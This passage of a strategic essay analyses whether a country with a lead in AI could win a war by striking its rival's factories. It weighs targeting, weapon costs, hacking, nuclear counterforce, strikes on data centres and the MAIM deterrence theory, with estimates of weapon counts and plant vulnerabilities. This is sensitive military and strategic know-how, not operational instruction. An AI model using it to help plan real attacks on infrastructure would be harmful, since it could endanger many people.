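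Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

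But the AI leader in Aschenbrenner's scenario eventually out-produces its rivals as well as having better weapons, because its robot factories multiply until it can make millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He also conceded that China could outbuild the United States, since in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. And the coalition in the Gulf had already spent decades building its superior weapons and training with them, while a new AI leader might have only the designs.

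In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets military intervention aside and considers a peaceful alternative, growing faster than rivals. He assumes that once machines can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, so that larger economies grow faster. In his simplest equation, a country's growth rate is its output, Y, multiplied by a constant, k, that is the same for every country. A country with three times its rival's output then grows three times as fast. An AI leader with a third of its rival's output could keep up only if its better AI tripled its own k.

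Davidson concludes that, allowing for trade, a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. He thinks its share could rise to about 70% if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, but he doubts that it could stop other countries from copying its technology. He also expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States even if it leads in AI, because most factories and workers are elsewhere.

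In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario replies that even a small country could do it with a head start of months or years, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. If progress ran at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of military technology. Davidson doubts that factories and machines could multiply that quickly. Assuming that nobody would attack is also a big assumption, since a rival that expected to become powerless would have good reason to.

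Two other writers discuss attacks on different targets. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examines attacks by the lagging country on the leader's data centres. A case for attacking factories has to draw on all of these arguments.

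### Finding bottlenecks and hidden plants

Attackers waste many weapons because they know too little about the enemy's industry. RAND could not find out how large China's raw material stocks were, and Israel may have chosen the wrong bottleneck when it bombed Iran's propellant mixers. An AI that could go through millions of customs records, job advertisements, satellite images and stolen files might work out which suppliers matter most.

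The medium campaign against China, with 100 plants and 37 hits on each, needed 29,600 weapons a year. If AI narrowed the list to the right 50 plants and reduced the hits on each to 20, and nothing else changed, the number would fall to 8,000.

Satellites could help find the rival's hidden plants. Pimpale expects large groups of radar satellites, which work at night and through clouds, to track even mobile missile launchers. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a system in 2028.

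AI can also help the rival to hide. Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND compared hiding with finding in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, they expect armies to use "fog of war machines", AI systems that direct decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. No known method is guaranteed to combine reports from many sensors quickly, and even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

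The RAND argument is strongest for drone workshops, tunnels and stores of parts, and much weaker for refineries and steelworks, which cannot move between satellite passes. An attacker also needs only a good guess about where to strike, so the lack of a guaranteed solution may not matter much.

A better objection is that the rival can study its own industry with far better records than any spy could steal. Even if its AI is months behind, it may be good enough to identify a part that only one plant makes. The rival's government can then stockpile the part or pay for a second plant before a war begins.

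### Designing cheap long-range weapons

Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, even without progress in robotics. His evidence comes from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on sales and administration, and nearly all of this work is mental. The other 31–51% goes to production and launches.

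If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by 68–80%. Pimpale thinks large savings are possible there too, because production includes a lot of engineering and the price of many parts mostly reflects design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

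His argument works best for satellites and interceptors that companies make in small numbers. When a company makes 100,000 identical drones, the design cost per drone is tiny, so most of the price covers materials, motors, explosives and assembly. AI might improve a cheap drone's range or accuracy, but it can cut the price much less than it can for a satellite or interceptor.

Better weapons may also lose to more numerous ones. The RAND team used the Lanchester square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength equals the effectiveness of each weapon times the square of the number of weapons. In an example that ScienceBlog reports, 300 advanced fighters meet 950 simpler drones, and each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. The drones could also cost less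 in total, since AI has removed the need for pilots.

The ratio of nine comes from the Me 262, a German jet about nine times as lethal as the American Mustang. The RAND team suggests this is about the largest advantage in quality that either side can expect against a capable enemy. By the square law, weapons nine times as good can match only three times as many enemy weapons, and to match ten times as many they would have to be 100 times as good.

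The law describes forces that shoot at each other, so it does not apply directly to missiles aimed at buildings. Superintelligence might also produce a larger advantage than past technology did. But the missiles still have to get past the rival's interceptors, and a larger manufacturer can build more of those. The rival can also use AI to improve its own cheap weapons. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small, specialised model that helps drones hit their targets can matter more than a far more powerful general one, and that a country can benefit without matching the leader's technology.

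### Better designs still need factories

A country with an AI lead would attack its rival's factories because it has fewer of its own, but it would need factories to turn a new missile design into the thousands of missiles the attack requires. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a version of this objection, on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to speed up their manufacture much in the short term.

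This circularity does not rule out the attack, because an attacker can destroy more than it spends. Suppose the leader makes $100 billion of weapons a year and the rival makes $300 billion. If the leader spends $20 billion on attacking factories, it has $80 billion left for everything else. To bring the rival down to $80 billion, it has to prevent $220 billion of production, or $11 for every dollar it spends on the attack.

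If each dollar prevented only $3 of production, the rival would still make $240 billion, three times the leader's remaining $80 billion, and the attack would have gained nothing. In general, if the rival produces R times as much as the leader, each dollar spent on strikes has to prevent more than R dollars of production to improve the ratio. Against a rival with ten times the output, an attack that destroyed nine times its own cost would make the leader's position worse. Nobody has shown that Ukraine's strikes on Russian drone factories would pass this test.

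AI can help by making each weapon cheaper or choosing a better target for it. Robot factories that build more robot factories would remove the circular problem of needing a large industrial base to destroy a rival's, but a leader that had them could soon out-produce its rival without attacking.

### A lead of months and weapons that take years

In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale puts the American AI lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. He estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build the forces for a disarming nuclear strike. If the lead stayed at seven months, the rival would match the AI the leader had when it started building 17 to 53 months before those forces were ready.

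Tomahawk missiles also take years to make, and the first US Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025).

People who think an AI lead would be decisive would answer that calendar time is misleading, because the leader could do 50 years of work in six months. That would require every part of the work to become 100 times as fast. Pimpale accepts that experiments would limit the pace however capable the AI became. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up.

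Suppose that 80% of a weapons project is mental work, which AI does 100 times as fast, while tests and manufacturing take as long as before. The project then takes 0.8/100 + 0.2, or about 21%, of the original time, so it runs about five times as fast. At that speed, a six-month lead is worth about two and a half years of ordinary progress. That is useful, but it is a twentieth of the 50 years that the lead would be worth if the whole project ran 100 times as fast.

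Theft could shorten the lead further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to stop the most determined state spies. A rival that steals a model still needs enough chips to run it. *AI 2027* predicts that spying will become much harder once AIs have replaced the human researchers who might leak secrets. Davidson agrees, but thinks that competitors learn more from products and publications than from spies.

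The leader also has to strike faster than the rival can repair its plants. Suppose again that the rival produces three times as much and has no slack, with its capacity split evenly among 100 plants. The leader has to keep 67 of them closed. If closing a plant takes 37 hits and half the weapons get through, each plant requires 74 weapons. The opening attack then takes about 5,000, roughly the entire American stock of Tomahawks and JASSMs. The table shows how many more it would take to keep the plants closed.

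| Average repair time | Plants to close each month | Weapons needed each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67 | 5,000 |
| 3 months | 22 | 1,700 |
| 12 months | 6 | 400 |

These figures overstate what the attacker could do, since they assume that it always knows which plants have reopened. The attacker gains far more from hitting targets that take a year to repair than those that take a month. But the rival's engineers would have AI too, and could use it to redesign missing parts, find other suppliers and plan repairs.

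### Hacking many factories at once

Hacking largely avoids the circularity problem, because a country with an AI lead can run thousands of copies of a hacking model without building any weapons. Aschenbrenner expected superhuman hacking to cripple much of an adversary's military. In tests, AI models can already break into well-protected company networks, but doing lasting damage to machinery also requires detailed knowledge of each plant.

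Hackers would probably be most useful supporting a missile attack. If they disabled radars and communications on the first day, and the share of missiles that got through rose from half to nearly all, the country with the AI lead would need only about half as many missiles.

The leader could not count on a second success as large as the first, because the rival would repair the flaws and protect its most important systems. The RAND team also thinks that AI could eventually favour defenders by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws. The team adds that an AI system guarding a network can itself become a target. An intruder who took control of it might gain access to everything it protects.

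A large AI lead matters more for hacking than for building missiles, because the leader's models may find flaws that the rival's models miss. How many more they would find is unknown. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the balance between attack and defence is unsettled and could decide how long any AI lead lasts.

### Preventing nuclear retaliation

A rival that was losing its industry might threaten to use nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. To undermine that ability by force, the country with the AI lead would have to destroy nearly all the rival's missile silos, mobile launchers and submarines before they could fire, and intercept the missiles fired by any that survived.

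Pimpale argues that this is physically possible but too expensive today. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the surface wake of a moving submarine. Satellites with lasers might find submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

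Missile defence is the most expensive part. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, stopping one warhead with 99% confidence takes six interceptors (1 − 0.45⁶), so 44 are enough for seven warheads. In Pimpale's illustration, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, so firing six interceptors at one missile costs $60 million. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, six would cost $600,000, and defence would for the first time be cheaper than attack. Pimpale suggests the country with the AI lead could put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

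Even very good defences might not stop every warhead. If the rival had 600 warheads and the first strike destroyed 95% of them, 30 would remain. If interceptors had a 99% chance of stopping each one, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would get through (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%). One argument Delaney collects is that even an early superintelligence might not be able to prevent retaliation. An attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch, and a country can keep its nuclear command systems off any outside network.

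The rival would also have time to respond, because it would almost certainly notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit. It could build more missiles, keep more submarines at sea, move its launchers into tunnels or prepare to fire at the first warning. Pimpale thinks the leader could overcome each of these measures more cheaply than the rival could take them. But he warns that the mere belief that AI might defeat nuclear deterrence would make governments quicker to launch.

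A leading country that could reliably disarm its rival would have little need to bomb factories, since it could demand surrender. Attacking factories makes more sense if the leading country is stronger in conventional war but still has to fear its rival's nuclear weapons. It would then have to limit the attack so that the rival preferred losing some industry to starting a nuclear war.

### The leader's own bottlenecks

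An AI leader also depends on plants that are hard to split up or replace. It trains and runs its models in large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. The largest need roughly a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan. Those factories are exposed to attack and rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has no real competitor.

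Iranian drones have already hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in March 2026. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later the Bahrain region was still offline and Amazon could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Amazon gave no date for repairs, and the Emirates considered putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

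In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. This was retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

Amazon's six-month outage is much longer than most shutdowns at Russian refineries, but repairs alone might take less time, since Amazon had little reason to rebuild while Iran could attack again. Amazon and Yandex also used these sites mainly for ordinary cloud services. The attacks therefore show that data centres are easy to damage, but not how much a similar attack would slow the development of a leading AI model.

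A rival might need far fewer weapons to attack the leader's computing power than the leader would need to attack factories. Suppose 20 sites held most of that computing power. If each site required 37 hits and half the weapons got through, attacking every site once would take about 1,500 weapons, less than a third of what the leader needed to close 67 plants. Replacing the destroyed chips would be slow if the rival had also damaged the factories that make them.

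Distance would protect many American data centres, as it protects American factories. China would have to rely on hacking, sabotage and drones launched from nearby, or on long-range missiles that Americans might mistake for nuclear ones. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) also predicts attacks through suppliers, and propaganda that encourages local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they need.

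The leader can keep copies of a trained model in many places, so bombing a data centre removes computing power without destroying the AI. Pimpale concludes that attacks on a rival's AI work only before the rival has trained sufficiently capable models. A country that falls behind therefore has a reason to strike first, while the leader is still years from having enough new weapons to attack that country's factories.

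### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the vulnerability of data centres could keep the peace. It calls this theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every country expects this, none should try.

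Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of steps a rival could take. The rival would begin by spying, then secretly tamper with the training of a model or the making of chips. If that failed, it could openly hack data centres, cooling systems or power plants, and then bomb them, though Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

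The leader could not easily protect its data centres. Those above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, so that the threat of attack remains credible. They also recommend building them far from cities and allowing inspections.

Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and gives his own odds for each:

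| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes, since raising each estimate by ten points gives 39% and lowering each by ten gives 15%. Delaney finds the logic of a Chinese attack strong but thinks China's leaders and institutions might find it hard to start one. He also lists objections from the wider debate. One is that no clear line marks when an AI project becomes intolerable, though this uncertainty can also deter the United States, which would not know how far it could safely go. Another is that China might prefer to catch up by copying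 or stealing models rather than risk war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think attacks on data centres could slow AI but not stop it, because researchers would keep finding ways to train models with less computing power and spread training over many sites. They also warn that if better security kept out hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to enforce the threat of attack, and a false report of a secret project could then start a war.

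Barnett and Scher (2025) add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the arrangement is stable only if countries can see and sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to break through.

These writers focus mainly on a peacetime race to build superintelligence. The threat to data centres would be much more credible after an attack on factories, because the rival would no longer be holding back to avoid a war. Delaney similarly argues that Chinese attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun in Taiwan. A country with an AI lead would therefore have to protect its own computing power before bombing its rival's industry, or do without it.

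### When such an attack could work

The attack is most likely to work against a rival that is only somewhat larger. If the rival produces one and a half to two times as much, the leader has to suppress 33–50% of its output. The rival would also have to depend on a few plants, or on foreign parts, that take a year or more to replace. The leader would need several thousand long-range weapons at the start, because a lead of a few months is too short to design and build them. It would also need enough surviving data centres, forces at the front that used up the rival's stocks, and war aims limited enough to avoid nuclear war.

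A country with an AI lead would probably fail to cripple a rival that made ten times as many of the weapons that mattered, spread their production widely and repaired damage within weeks. It would also fail if the rival's AI was only months behind, or if the rival destroyed the leader's data centres or chip supply first. Against China, the United States would probably have the same limited goal with an AI lead as without one, which is to reduce output of a few weapons such as long-range missiles. AI might help by finding real bottlenecks in their supply.

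A longer lead would improve the leader's chances, but only up to a point. If AI made it possible to multiply factories quickly, the leader could overtake its rival by building more, without attacking. An attack is most useful when AI can multiply the leader's stock of missiles within a year or two but cannot yet expand its whole industry.
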